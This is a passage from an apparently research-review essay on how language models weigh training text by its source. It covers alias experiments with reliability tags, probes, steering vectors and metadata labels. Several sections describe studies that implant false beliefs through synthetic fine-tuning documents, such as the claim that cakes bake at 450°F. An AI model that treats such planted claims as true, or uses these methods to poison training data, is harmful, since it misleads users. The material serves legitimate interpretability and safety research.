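Huang and colleagues also prove a minimum strength for the inference. If each group contains $m_{\text{train}}$ people with both facts in training and $m_{\text{test}}$ people with only one, the correct missing fact scores higher than every wrong answer by at least $\min\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\, 1\}$. Their small experiment has one person of the first kind and three of the second, so the lead is at least about 0.58. In the single-matrix version, the correct fact has no lead over other answers of its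 kind. The proof assumes a fixed attention pattern, and the researchers leave the full version for the two-matrix network to future work.

The theory applies to part of the alias experiment. It shows how gradient descent can make a model draw conclusions about a new subject even though the training loss doesn't reward them, much as Pythia answers "scientist" after training only on "bgn Darwin". But it doesn't explain why the tags have different effects. Huang and colleagues cite the 2023 workshop paper on out-of-context meta-learning as related work, but their main experiments have no reliability markers or second training stage. In their simple network, an answer's score is the sum of one part for the person and one for the type of fact. If a tag only added a third part, it would shift the scores by the same amount for every person and have no effect when the test question omitted the tag.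 But implicit meta-learning requires the tag to change what the model stores about the alias.

The two theories also make different predictions about batch size. Huang and colleagues' result holds for gradient flow and for gradient descent with sufficiently small steps on the full training loss, where there are no differences between batches. If implicit meta-learning came from this bias alone, it should persist under full-batch training. It disappeared there in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, which is evidence against this explanation unless the model had learned too little for any gap to appear.

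## Stored definitions and learned tag meanings as explanations

Gradient alignment concerns how training might produce the effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a second hypothesis, selective retrieval, for what the trained model does when it answers a question about bgn, and they consider the two compatible. They also discuss a simpler interpretation, that the model has merely learned what the tags mean.

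### Storing definitions in different places

The selective retrieval hypothesis assumes that a language model stores facts in its parameters, but it doesn't depend on exactly how. It has three steps:

1. In Stage 1, the model stores definitions with the reliable tag slightly differently from those with the unreliable tag, perhaps only because the tags are different strings.
2. The model learns to retrieve stored definitions when it answers questions. Reliably tagged definitions help with the training questions, so it learns to retrieve them more often than the others.
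3. In Stage 2, new definitions end up in places similar to those of the old definitions with the same tag, so the model retrieves the new reliably tagged ones more often too.

A toy memory shows how this could work. Suppose the model stores a link by adding $v k^\top$ to a matrix, where the vector $v$ stands for the name and the key $k$ stands for the text before the name. When a later text produces the key $q$, the matrix returns

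$$(v k^\top)\, q = (k \cdot q)\, v,$$

so the name comes back with a strength equal to the overlap between the two keys. Let $a$ be a vector of length one that stands for the alias. After the reliable tag the key is $(a, 0)$, and after the unreliable tag it is $(0, a)$. A test question contains no tag, and Stage 1 has taught the model to turn it into the key $(0.9a,\, 0.2a)$. The model then retrieves "Darwin" for bgn at strength 0.9 but "Curie" for qwe at only 0.2. When the original tag precedes the alias, both names come back at full strength, which fits the nearly equal training losses for the two kinds of definition.

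The same example connects the hypothesis to gradient alignment. For one matrix and one token from each text, the inner product of the definition's gradient and the question's gradient is $(\delta_D \cdot \delta_Q)(k \cdot q)$, where each $\delta$ is the rate at which that text's loss changes with the matrix's output. If keys overlap more for the reliable tag, the gradients will tend to align more, so the measured alignment is also consistent with selective retrieval.

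### Facts a model has learned but cannot use

Step 2 requires that a model can store a fact without being able to retrieve it for a question. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes an extreme case in which a model memorised biographies, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact, and was then trained on questions about half of the people. It could answer almost no questions about the other half, even after training on each person's biography 1,350 times. It did much better when the biographies came in more varied forms, whereas the definitions in the alias experiment differ only in their tags.

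Step 3 works only if practice at retrieving some stored facts helps the model retrieve others. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves this for a very simple network. Fine-tuning doesn't have to revisit every fact, but it must cover enough of the relations and sentence patterns through which the network stored its facts, or some will remain inaccessible. The alias experiment uses a single definition pattern for each tag, so coverage should be easy. But the network in the proof stores all its facts before retrieval practice begins, whereas the Stage 2 definitions arrive after the practice.

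Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned models on statements such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and tested whether the models could infer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. In their account, some model components store the new fact as changes to their parameters, earlier ones turn the question into a suitable query, and later ones convert "Tokyo" into "Japanese". They propose that models learn to do this when they train on the consequences of facts they already know. When they tested this with further training, models failed to make such inferences if all the facts came after their consequences.

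In Stage 1, the model gets similar practice by training repeatedly on questions whose answers follow from definitions it has already seen. Feng and colleagues say the 2023 version of the alias paper theorised about related mechanisms. Their own experiments have no tags, so they support the idea of learned retrieval but not the claim that retrieval favours one source.

One of their results suggests a more precise version of that claim. Feng and colleagues found that models store new facts in both early and late layers, and that the layer determines which inferences the model can make. Fine-tuning only the early layers on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" let the model infer "Japanese", but fine-tuning only the late layers did not. Answering what bgn did for a living also requires combining a new fact, that bgn stands for Darwin, with a known one, that Darwin was a scientist. If Stage 1 led the model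 to store unreliably tagged definitions mostly in late layers, it could complete "qwe Curie" correctly but still fail to answer that qwe was a scientist.

Feng and colleagues also provide a way to check this. For each component $C$, they compute

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R,$$

where $R$ measures how well the original model answers, for example by the log-probability of the right answer, and $R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C]$ is the same measure after only that component receives its fine-tuned parameters. Computing these scores separately for the two tags after Stage 2 would show whether the useful changes occur in different places. No such measurement seems to have been published.

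### What a probe should find

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested selective retrieval with linear probes. Such a probe takes the model's activations $h$ for a question about an alias and estimates the probability that its definition had the reliable tag:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

The researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on some aliases and test the probe on others. The probe can succeed only if the tag shifts the activations in roughly the same direction across aliases.

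The expected probe result depends on how the retrieval works. The model may check the tag at answer time. When it processes "qwe", it would retrieve the fact that the definition had the unreliable tag and therefore not use "Curie". Its activations would then have to contain information about the tag, and the probe should beat chance if that information is linearly readable.

Another possibility is that the model never recalls the tag and simply retrieves more from one place than from another, as in the toy memory. The activations would then contain $0.9v$ for bgn and $0.2v$ for qwe. Suppose each name's vector is $v = c + u$, where $c$ is common to all names and $u$ belongs to one person and averages out over many people. The average score $w \cdot h$ then differs between the two groups by

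$$0.9\, w \cdot c - 0.2\, w \cdot c = 0.7\, w \cdot c.$$

If the names share a large common part, the probe should succeed here too. If they don't, the two groups could have the same average activations even though the model uses one kind of definition much more than the other.

### The probe fails when the tag comes first

The probes used a model that had completed Stage 1 but not Stage 2. One task was to tell whether an alias had a definition in the training data, and the other was to tell which tag the definition had. Each probe's questions were all of the same type, every alias was three tokens long, and no alias appeared in both the probe's training and test sets. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on both tasks.

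| Order in the definition | Example | Was there a definition? | Which tag did it have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag first (standard) | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | Probe fails | Probe fails |
| Alias first | xyz qwerty Cleopatra | Probe succeeds | Probe succeeds |

The reversal curse probably explains the contrast. When the alias comes first, the model has to predict the tag after "xyz", so it learns to link the alias to the tag and can recall the tag when later asked about xyz. When the tag comes first, the model never has to predict it from the alias.

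Implicit meta-learning occurs with both orders, which suggests that the effect doesn't require the tag to be readable from the activations. The researchers conclude that the model probably doesn't check the tag when it answers. They also think it unlikely that the model works out whether an alias had a true definition, since the tags matched truth perfectly in Stage 1.

The conclusion is reasonable, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues rightly call a failed probe only "some evidence". A linear probe can miss a lot, as the failure on the first task shows. The model answers questions better when an alias has a true definition than when it has none, so the definitions must affect its activations. But the definition of xyz makes "queen" more likely and another makes "scientist" more likely, and these changes may not share a direction that a probe could find.

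The probe could also do badly because the model rarely uses any definition. Suppose the model retrieved 30% of the reliably tagged definitions and 20% of the others (invented figures). Even a probe that detected every retrieval, and output "reliable" only when one occurred, would be correct on just 30% of the reliably tagged half of the test set and 80% of the other half, or 55% overall. With a limited number of aliases, this would be hard to distinguish from chance.

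*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports that a model can recall some facts that don't support any wider generalization. One of its tests is whether a model that has learned to answer "crab" for Paris will also answer "crab" for Munich. A fact's linear readability before fine-tuning predicted such generalization better than the model's ability to recall the fact. A model may therefore have access to a tag that a linear probe can't find, which is a further reason for caution. But the result also makes it somewhat less likely that such a tag would guide answers to many different questions, which supports the researchers' reading.

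Success with alias-first definitions isn't conclusive either, since a model may carry information in its activations without using it. Testing whether the model uses it would require an intervention, such as removing the direction the probe found and checking whether the gap between the tags disappears.

### Retrieval without checking the tag

Krasheninnikov and colleagues respond to the failed probe by refining the hypothesis. The model may learn to retrieve definitions only from where it stores the reliably tagged ones. For an alias with no definition there, it would retrieve random noise, so it would not need any information about the tag when answering.

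The researchers find this plausible but wonder why nothing in the model would indicate that it had retrieved something random. The toy memory gives one possible explanation. If the vectors for different names have little in common, the average of many real name vectors will resemble the average of many random vectors. A linear probe could then miss the difference, even though each name still affects the answer.

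Two other findings fit the refined version less well. False definitions slightly lower the model's scores in Stage 1, so the model must use them to some extent, and "only" is too strong. The toy memory allows for this with its strength of 0.2. The new tag's better result on entity attribution is harder to explain. If the model had learned to look mainly where reliably tagged definitions are stored, a tag it had never seen shouldn't do better, unless the definitions already stored there interfere with new ones.

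A model may also retrieve a stored fact by more than one route. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes a method that replaces selected parts of a pre-trained model with their fine-tuned versions. It identifies two routes, one that adds information while the model reads the tokens of a person's name and one that recalls it at the last token before the answer. Some facts need both routes, and for others either is enough. A tag could therefore affect only one route, which a single account of where the model stores definitions would miss.

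In their July 2024 summary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the original selective retrieval hypothesis as "wrong / incomplete as stated". "Incomplete" seems more accurate, because the probe is evidence against the model checking the tag when it answers, but doesn't settle whether the model stores the two kinds of definition differently.

### "Is" and "is not"

A sceptic might say that none of this is necessary. In Stage 1, the model learns that one tag means something like "is" and the other "is not". In Stage 2, it trains on statements equivalent to "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe isn't Curie", so it would be unsurprising if it then treated bgn as Darwin but didn't treat qwe as Curie.

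Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this interpretation insightful but not a principled explanation. Knowing what a tag means would help the model use a definition in its prompt, but this doesn't explain why the tag should change what the model learns from a training step. They also doubt that anyone could have predicted the effect from this interpretation alone.

In one test, Egor Krasheninnikov and his coauthors skipped Stage 1 and fine-tuned a model only on the Stage 2 definitions, with "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model had already learned these words in pre-training, so if a learned meaning were enough, the usual gaps should have appeared.

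| Training | Gap when naming the person | Gap on questions about attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Random tags, with Stage 1 | Yes | Yes |
| "Is" and "is not", without Stage 1 | Yes | No |

The first gap favours the sceptic, because it shows that a marker's meaning can affect what a model learns from a statement, even though the loss doesn't reward this. But the second gap didn't appear, which favours the researchers, because a model that had really learned "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe isn't Curie" should also give better answers about where bgn lived. Knowing what the words meant was apparently not enough to reproduce the main result.

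However, a weakness of the comparison is that only the model with random tags had been trained in Stage 1 to answer questions about thousands of aliases. The model with "is" and "is not" may have been so poor at using any definition to answer questions about attributes that no gap could appear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention the test only in a footnote, without scores. A fairer version would keep Stage 1 but give all its definitions the same neutral tag, then introduce "is" and "is not" in Stage 2.

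The reply also separates meaning from learning too sharply. In the toy memory, a training step changes the matrix in proportion to the key $k$, which depends on how the model processes the text before the name. If the model has learned that a tag means "is not", it may process the alias that follows differently and so produce a different key. A step on "bgn Darwin" might then change what the model associates with bgn in general, while a step on "qwe Curie" might only train it to output "Curie" after that tag and alias.

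A learned meaning could contribute to the effect, but only if we also assume something about where the training step stores the definition. That assumption is very close to the first step of selective retrieval. The reply rebuts the claim that the effect is obvious once the tags have meanings, but it doesn't show that the meanings are irrelevant.

Other results suggest that a known meaning has limited influence by itself. In *Believe It or Not*, the apparent credibility of sources made no strong difference, although the model presumably knew from pre-training which kinds of source were credible. The small model trained from scratch on numbers also showed the effect, though only weakly, even though it had no words for "is" and "is not".

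### Training order is readable from activations

*Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, shows that a linear probe can recover some of an alias's training history. The researchers took 16,000 famous people from the same database and again replaced their names with aliases. The training data consisted of four questions with answers about each person, without tags or definitions. The researchers divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, on one group after another, with five passes through each.

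They then asked the model questions such as what an alias means, in a wording it had not trained on, and averaged its activations for each group. Along one direction in the activations, the six averages lay in the order in which the model had trained on the groups. Probes could tell aliases in the first group from aliases in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases the probes had not trained on.

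| Test | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| First group or last group, after six stages | Over 90% |
| The same, after 30 more passes through all the data mixed together | About 63% |
| The model itself reports the stage, after training to do so | 79.8% |
| In which of two stages a particular question appeared | About 60% |
| All the data mixed from the start | 50% |

The second result resembles implicit meta-learning in one respect. During the 30 mixed passes, nothing in the training data rewarded the model for distinguishing early aliases from late ones, yet much of the distinction remained. The researchers suggest that gradient descent creates no pressure to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the training objective. A difference in storage between the two tags might survive Stage 2 for the same reason.

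The direction isn't a simple timestamp. When the researchers trained again on an earlier group, that group's average moved to the most recent end, and training longer on a group moved its average further the same way. To check whether the probe was only detecting the model's confidence or the size of its activations, they matched the groups on six statistics of the activations and, separately, on seven statistics of the model's output. Each kind of matching lowered accuracy more than randomly discarding the same amount of data did, but only at two of the last ten token positions.

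The study shows that linear probes can generalize to new aliases, even in a model smaller than the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, so a general inability to do this doesn't explain why the probe for selective retrieval failed. But the two tasks aren't equally hard. Training order separates whole groups of people and affects every text about them, whereas a tag appears in only one of the six texts about an alias. The probes for training order also had more aliases to learn from, with about 2,100 per group, compared with at most 1,000 per tag before the researchers removed those of the wrong length. The weak result for particular questions, which disappeared after mixed training, may be the closer comparison.

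Training order also can't explain the gap between the tags directly, since Stage 2 mixes them.

The third test suggests a useful follow-up experiment, training a model to report which tag an alias's definition had. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger did something similar when they fine-tuned a model, already trained in two stages, to report the stage in which it had learned certain aliases. It could then do so for other aliases. This shows that the model can use information about the stage, though not that it normally does. If a model trained to report tags succeeded on new aliases, it would have access to the tag even though the linear probe had failed. If it failed too, the case against a check at answer time would be much stronger.

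### One vector or hundreds of links

Other work suggests that fine-tuning often does something much simpler than storing facts. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices whose output is added to the model's own. In one task, the model learned to prefer either risky or safe options and could then describe itself as having that preference. Other tasks came from Treutlein and colleagues, in which a codename stands for an undisclosed city or function.

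When the researchers trained these matrices in a single layer, the vectors the matrices added to the model's activations pointed along almost the same line for any text, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar that was unrelated to the tasks. Training had in effect produced a steering vector, a fixed vector that pushes the model towards a concept. Wang and colleagues also trained such a vector directly, without LoRA, and the results were often as good or better. They suggest that the model already has a representation of, say, caution, and that fine-tuning merely activates it.

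A constant vector can't explain how a model learns 960 definitions in Stage 2. If the same vector pushed the model towards Darwin on every text, the model would treat qwe and every other alias as Darwin too. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in the codename tasks by adding the vector only at the codename's tokens. But each of these models had only one city or function to learn, so their experiments don't test whether one model can hold many links between names and what they stand for.

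To extend the mechanism to the alias experiment, the model would need a different vector for each alias and a way to recognise when to add it. Recognising an alias takes some work, because the model reads it as several tokens that may also occur in other aliases. A matrix that links each alias to its own vector is the toy memory again, with one term for each definition:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{960} v_i k_i^\top.$$

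This works only if the links don't interfere too much with one another. If the keys and name vectors were random directions in $n$ dimensions, the right link would contribute 1 to the right name's score, and the other 959 links would add noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{959}/n$. The LoRA matrices that Wang and colleagues trained have 64 dimensions, which gives noise of about 0.48. With hundreds of possible names, a wrong one would often score higher than the right one. With 1,000 dimensions the noise falls to about 0.03, and the model could hold all the links easily. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained all of their model's parameters across many layers, so capacity is unlikely to be a problem, though a memory of this kind is no longer the simple mechanism that Wang and colleagues found.

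Steering vectors might still explain what the model learns about the tags, because Stage 1 has only two tags. Training could attach one vector to each tag, which would change how the model processes the alias and name that follow. One could test this more concrete version of the learned-meaning interpretation by freezing the model's other parameters in Stage 1 and training only the two vectors. If Stage 2 then produced the usual gap, a simple change in how the model processes each tag would be enough to change what it learns from the definitions.

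## Other evidence that models weigh training text by its source

Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied implicit meta-learning only with toy datasets, and they say an important next step is to study it with the data that real language models train on. Other researchers have tested related questions with news sources, writing styles, web addresses and invented documents. A model that favours one source in such a test shows implicit meta-learning only if it learned the cue that identifies the source in earlier training, the new texts differ only in that cue, no training question rewards using the new texts, and the test prompt omits the cue.

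### Two news sources that disagree about chatbots

Berglund and colleagues ran the experiment most similar to the alias experiment, using fictitious chatbots such as Pangolin. They first tested whether GPT-3 could act as one of these chatbots after training only on descriptions of it. With 300 copies of a single description, the model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. With paraphrases instead of copies, it reached 17%.

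Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite experiment 1c as related work. In that experiment, the model had to combine two training documents, as in the example of Latent AI's chatbot, and the best model scored 9%. The sources in experiment 1c are all equally reliable. Experiment 2 tests reliability, but they don't discuss it.

Experiment 2 uses training data about 60 chatbots. Each chatbot has a description that opens with "TechNews" and a conflicting one that opens with "BusinessNews". Forty of the chatbots also have descriptions without a source, which agree with one of the two. The reliability of TechNews is the share of these unsourced descriptions that agree with it. The other 20 have only the conflicting descriptions. Berglund and his coauthors fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on this data, then asked it what each of these 20 chatbots does and counted how often its answer matched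 the TechNews description.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that match TechNews (average of five runs) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| 90% | 100% | 0 points |
| 75% | 92% | 6 points |
| 50% | 60% | 7 points |

When TechNews was 75% reliable, the model chose it more than 75% of the time. This strategy gives more correct answers than matching the source's reliability, since always choosing TechNews would be correct 75% of the time, while choosing it three times in four would be correct about 63% of the time.

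The last row should be close to 50%. With 20 test chatbots, 60% means 12 matches, and coin tosses would give 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so the excess over 50% may be chance. But "TechNews" also sounds like the better authority on chatbots, and the model may have picked up that impression in pre-training. The random tags in the alias experiment avoid this problem.

The experiment meets the third condition, because no unsourced description confirms either account of the 20 test chatbots. But the model learns which source is reliable and learns the new descriptions in the same fine-tuning run. The result therefore resembles the joint version of the alias experiment and can't show that earlier training changed how the model learned later. Imran and colleagues treat the two papers' findings as one phenomenon, but only the alias experiment separates the two stages.

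The scores near 100% may also overstate the preference. Because the two descriptions conflict, a model that assigns only slightly more probability to the TechNews version can still give it as the answer every time. In the alias experiment, each alias has one definition, so the score depends on how much the model uses that definition.

The test only requires the model to recall a description. Berglund and his coauthors also tested whether a model would act as the chatbot that the more reliable source described, but they call those early results inconclusive.

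### Formal prose and invented newspapers

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, used longer and more varied texts. They invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting biographies, written in different styles. Each biography covers a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer, and the training data present each version in five wordings. After fine-tuning Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the conflicting facts:

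$$Pr(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[p_\theta(s_{A,i}) > p_\theta(s_{B,i})\right].$$

Here $s_{A,i}$ and $s_{B,i}$ state the same kind of fact, as given in styles $A$ and $B$. The score is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the model prefers style $A$'s version. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Style $A$ over style $B$ | Birth date | Employer | Average of all five facts |
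|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1% | 55.0% | 63.9% |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6% | 52.5% | 60.7% |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5% | 60.2% | 61.8% |
| Correct over poor spelling | 74.5% | 54.0% | 59.5% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The model favours formal and correctly spelled text, though birth dates account for much of the effect. Without birth dates, the preference for newspapers over social media falls to 56.5% (calculated from the other four scores). The preference for newspapers grows with size across the Pythia models, much as implicit meta-learning does, and reaches 77.3% in the 6.9-billion-parameter version.

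Short factual statements read more like newspaper prose than like a novel, which could explain the preference without any difference in trust. Li and his coauthors therefore repeated the test with statements in the style of a novel. The average preference for newspapers over novels hardly changed, at 64.8%, which counts against this explanation. But the preference fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for fields of study, so the size of the effect for a given kind of fact depends heavily on the wording of the test statements.

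The comparison of styles fails the second condition. One of the novel-style biographies begins "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803", and a model could learn less from such a sentence because the extra words make the date harder to pick out. In a separate test without conflicting facts, the model learned newspaper and scientific prose faster and ended up more accurate on it. That could be because it gives those styles more weight or because their facts are easier to pick out.

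Another experiment by Li and his coauthors fits the conditions much better. They put "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two sets in front of otherwise neutral biographies. For some people, but not the test people, the training data also contained $m$ biographies without a newspaper that supported the first set's version and $n$ that supported the second's. The model had almost no preference between the two sets when $m$ and $n$ were equal, but when one set had more support, it came to favour that set's claims about the test people too.

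This is good independent evidence that a model can learn a source's record and apply it to new claims. It has the same limit as the chatbot experiment, because the model trains on everything in one run. It is also unclear what the model learned about the newspapers, because the preferred ones both agree with other texts and report whatever the training data repeat most often. For example, if $m$ is nine and $n$ is one, ten texts state the first version of a person's life and only two state the second.

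### Useful because it recurs

A 2024 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, a series by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, defines usefulness solely by repetition. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter. The models stored about two bits per parameter with enough training, but only about one when each fact appeared just 100 times.

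They then mixed biographies of two groups of people. One eighth of the training text, which they call useful, described a limited group whose members each appeared at least 100 times. The rest, which they call junk, came from a pool of 100 million people, so in their examples each person appeared 0.05 to 0.2 times on average. The junk sharply reduced what the model stored about the useful group, but adding a special token to the start of every useful text prevented most of the loss.

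| Appearances of each useful person | Loss of capacity without the token | Loss of capacity with the token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | None |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | – |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | – |

The losses are relative to a model that saw each useful person 100 times and no junk. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the token only at 100 and 300 appearances per useful person. When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it did no damage even without a token. The harm evidently comes from large numbers of facts that hardly ever recur, because learning them is wasted effort.

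The same random procedure generates both groups of biographies, so none of them are true or false. The token only indicates that the person will probably come up again, so a false rumour repeated on thousands of pages would count as useful. The tags in the alias experiment instead indicate whether a definition agrees with the answers, a difference that Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out.

The experiment also fails the second and third conditions, because useful and junk texts differ in frequency as well as in the token, and storing facts about a person who will appear 99 more times directly lowers the training loss.

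The result still matters for real training data because it shows that a simple marker can have a very large effect on what a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting domain names such as wikipedia.org in front of every document, and expect models to learn automatically which sites are rich in knowledge. Their experiment supports this for sites whose facts recur. These may often include accurate sites, because many pages repeat well-established facts, but this training would not particularly favor accurate sites over popular ones.

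### Web addresses in front of training documents

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried something similar on ordinary text. During pre-training, they put a web address or similar label before each document, then removed the labels for the last part so that the model would also work without them. This sped up pre-training by as much as 33%. Adding a suitable label to the prompt improved results further and could reduce harmful outputs.

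A source label can affect a model in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model has parameters $\theta$ before it trains on a document with label $s$, and $\theta_s$ afterwards. Let $q$ be a question that doesn't mention the label, and $a$ the answer that the document supports. Two quantities then separate the effects:

$$A_s = \log p_{\theta_s}(a \mid q) - \log p_{\theta}(a \mid q), \qquad C_s = \log p_{\theta_s}(a \mid s, q) - \log p_{\theta_s}(a \mid q).$$

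$A_s$ measures absorption, the change in the model's answer when no label is in the prompt. $C_s$ measures conditioning, the further change when the label is there. Invented numbers show how they can come apart:

| Label on the document | Probability of $a$ before training | After, without the label | After, with the label | $A_s$ | $C_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable site | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
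| Unreliable site | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

In this example, the model has learned both documents equally well when it sees their labels, but it has absorbed more from the reliable site. Implicit meta-learning is a difference in $A_s$ between documents that are alike except for their labels. A model could have learned which site is reliable and still have the same $A_s$ for both.

Adding a label to the prompt helps through conditioning, but it is harder to tell whether conditioning also explains the faster pre-training. Gao and colleagues compared overall performance, so their result doesn't show whether the model absorbed more from some sites than from others. A label might help simply because it indicates a document's subject and style, which the model would otherwise have to infer from the opening lines. The researchers say they have no mechanistic explanation. They also trained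 each model only once because of the cost, though they argue that results would vary little between runs.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues found a drawback of training with labels that fits this simpler account. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), they trained models on strings generated by context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building sequences of symbols. They wrote the rules, so they knew the hidden properties behind each string. With short prompts, models trained with labels were worse at inferring these properties than models trained without labels. With longer prompts, they did about equally well.

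The researchers conclude that training with labels makes a model worse at inferring the hidden properties from little text. A model that can read a property off a label gets less practice at inferring it. The grammars contain no facts that could be true or false, so the experiment can't show whether a model gives one source's claims more weight than another's. It does show that any benefit from labels depends on how much other information the prompt provides.

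Some studies put the sources in the prompt rather than in the training data. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models conflicting information from invented sources. The models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025) measures how well models judge sources, and all the models it covers fall well short of perfect. Its discussion proposes pre-training with source labels as a possible remedy, but notes that existing models trained this way are small proofs of concept.

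Both studies fail the fourth condition because the model can see the source when it answers. They therefore don't show whether the model learned more from credible sources during training.

### Invented documents with borrowed authority

*Believe It or Not* most directly tests whether apparent authority matters in natural-looking training text. The researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then had a language model turn it into news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents. In the standard setup, they fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

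They measured belief in more ways than the alias experiment does. The model had to write code for a smart oven, estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and defend its view over four turns against a second model that argued for the truth. On most of these tests, the model kept acting on plausible false claims, but it abandoned claims that contradict basic science more easily.

*Believe It or Not* tests the effect of authority by comparing four revisions of the same documents. The researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to change as little as possible about the documents apart from their authority.

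| Revision | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions | No clear difference |
| Believable fictional people and institutions | No clear difference |
| No people, institutions or other signs of credibility | No clear difference |
| Everyday language in place of technical terms | Somewhat lower on some tests |

The lower scores for everyday language agree with Li and colleagues' results for formal prose, but they are just as hard to interpret. The revisions also made the documents more generic, and the largest drop came on a test that gives the model highly technical descriptions.

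The first three rows are the more important evidence. Apart from some unavoidable differences in wording, their documents nearly meet all four conditions. The model could have learned from pre-training which institutions are credible, nothing in the fine-tuning data rewarded it for believing them, and the test questions can leave out the institutions. If ordinary pre-training taught models to absorb much more from reputable institutions, these rows should show some difference.

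However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Belief usually emerges between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and for the more plausible claims it is already high at 10,000. The experiment used four times that many, so a model might end up believing a claim whether it learned a lot or a little from each document. The comparison would be more sensitive at around 2,000. The institutions' names also appear within the text, possibly after the claim, and in the alias experiment the effect weakened or vanished when the tag came last. The researchers also didn't check whether Llama already treated the named institutions as more credible.

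Other features of the documents mattered more. Belief rose substantially when the documents stated the claim more directly and no longer contradicted the invented world. Making them more realistic did much less, although some of the originals contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", an obvious sign that nobody had checked the text. The model's prior probability for a claim also predicted success well, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. This fits the alias experiment with uninformative tags, where models still absorbed a definition more when other texts agreed with it.

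The evidence on explicit statements that a claim is false is mixed. When the alias paper tested "is not" as a tag, the words affected whether a model could name the person but not its answers about the person's life. In *Believe It or Not*, researchers told a model after training that it had just trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Its belief in the claim fell only slightly, whereas a model that had merely read the claim in its prompt dropped it much more often. A warning at test time can't undo what the model has already absorbed, but this result doesn't show what the same warning would do inside the training documents.

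The effect of a prefix depends on what it contains. *Believe It or Not* puts the same meaningless marker before every invented document and excludes the marker from the training loss. Together with the ordinary web pages, this makes the model less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but the model still treats the claim as true when asked about it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the prefix contains the claim itself, and the model learns to rely on its prompt. The results probably differ because a model can predict a document's claim from a prefix that contains it, but has to store the claim in its parameters when the prefix is a meaningless marker. An experiment on source labels should therefore use labels that identify only the source.

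### A decisive test on natural data

Some of the experiments so far use natural text but don't control the sources' track records. The rest control the track records but train the model on them together with the new claims. A better test would keep the two stages of the alias experiment and replace its definitions with real documents.

In Stage 1, researchers could randomly assign ordinary web pages to invented sites, so that every site has the same mix of subjects, styles and lengths. They would change some facts on one site's pages to contradict the rest of the training data. On a second site's pages, they would leave the facts correct but rewrite the same number of sentences, so that clumsy editing doesn't distinguish the false pages. A third site would have errors on half as many pages, providing the neutral comparison that the alias experiment lacks.

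Stage 2 would introduce new documents about subjects the model has no other information about. Each document would appear under the reliable site's name in one run and under the unreliable site's name in another. Any average difference in how much the model absorbs would have to come from the names, because the documents are otherwise identical.

| Hold fixed | Vary |
|---|---|
| The wording, length and subject of each Stage 2 document | Which site's name it carries |
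| The number of pages from each site in Stage 1 | The share of pages with false claims |
| The number of times the model sees each new document | That number between experiments, starting from one |
| Questions that mention no site | Questions about recall, and questions that require further inference |

To separate the effects of truth and repetition, stage 1 could include two accurate sites and two inaccurate ones, with one site of each kind repeating its claims on many of its own pages. If the model later absorbed more from both accurate sites, it would have learned to favor accuracy, but if it absorbed more from the two repetitive ones, it would have learned to favor repetition, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did.

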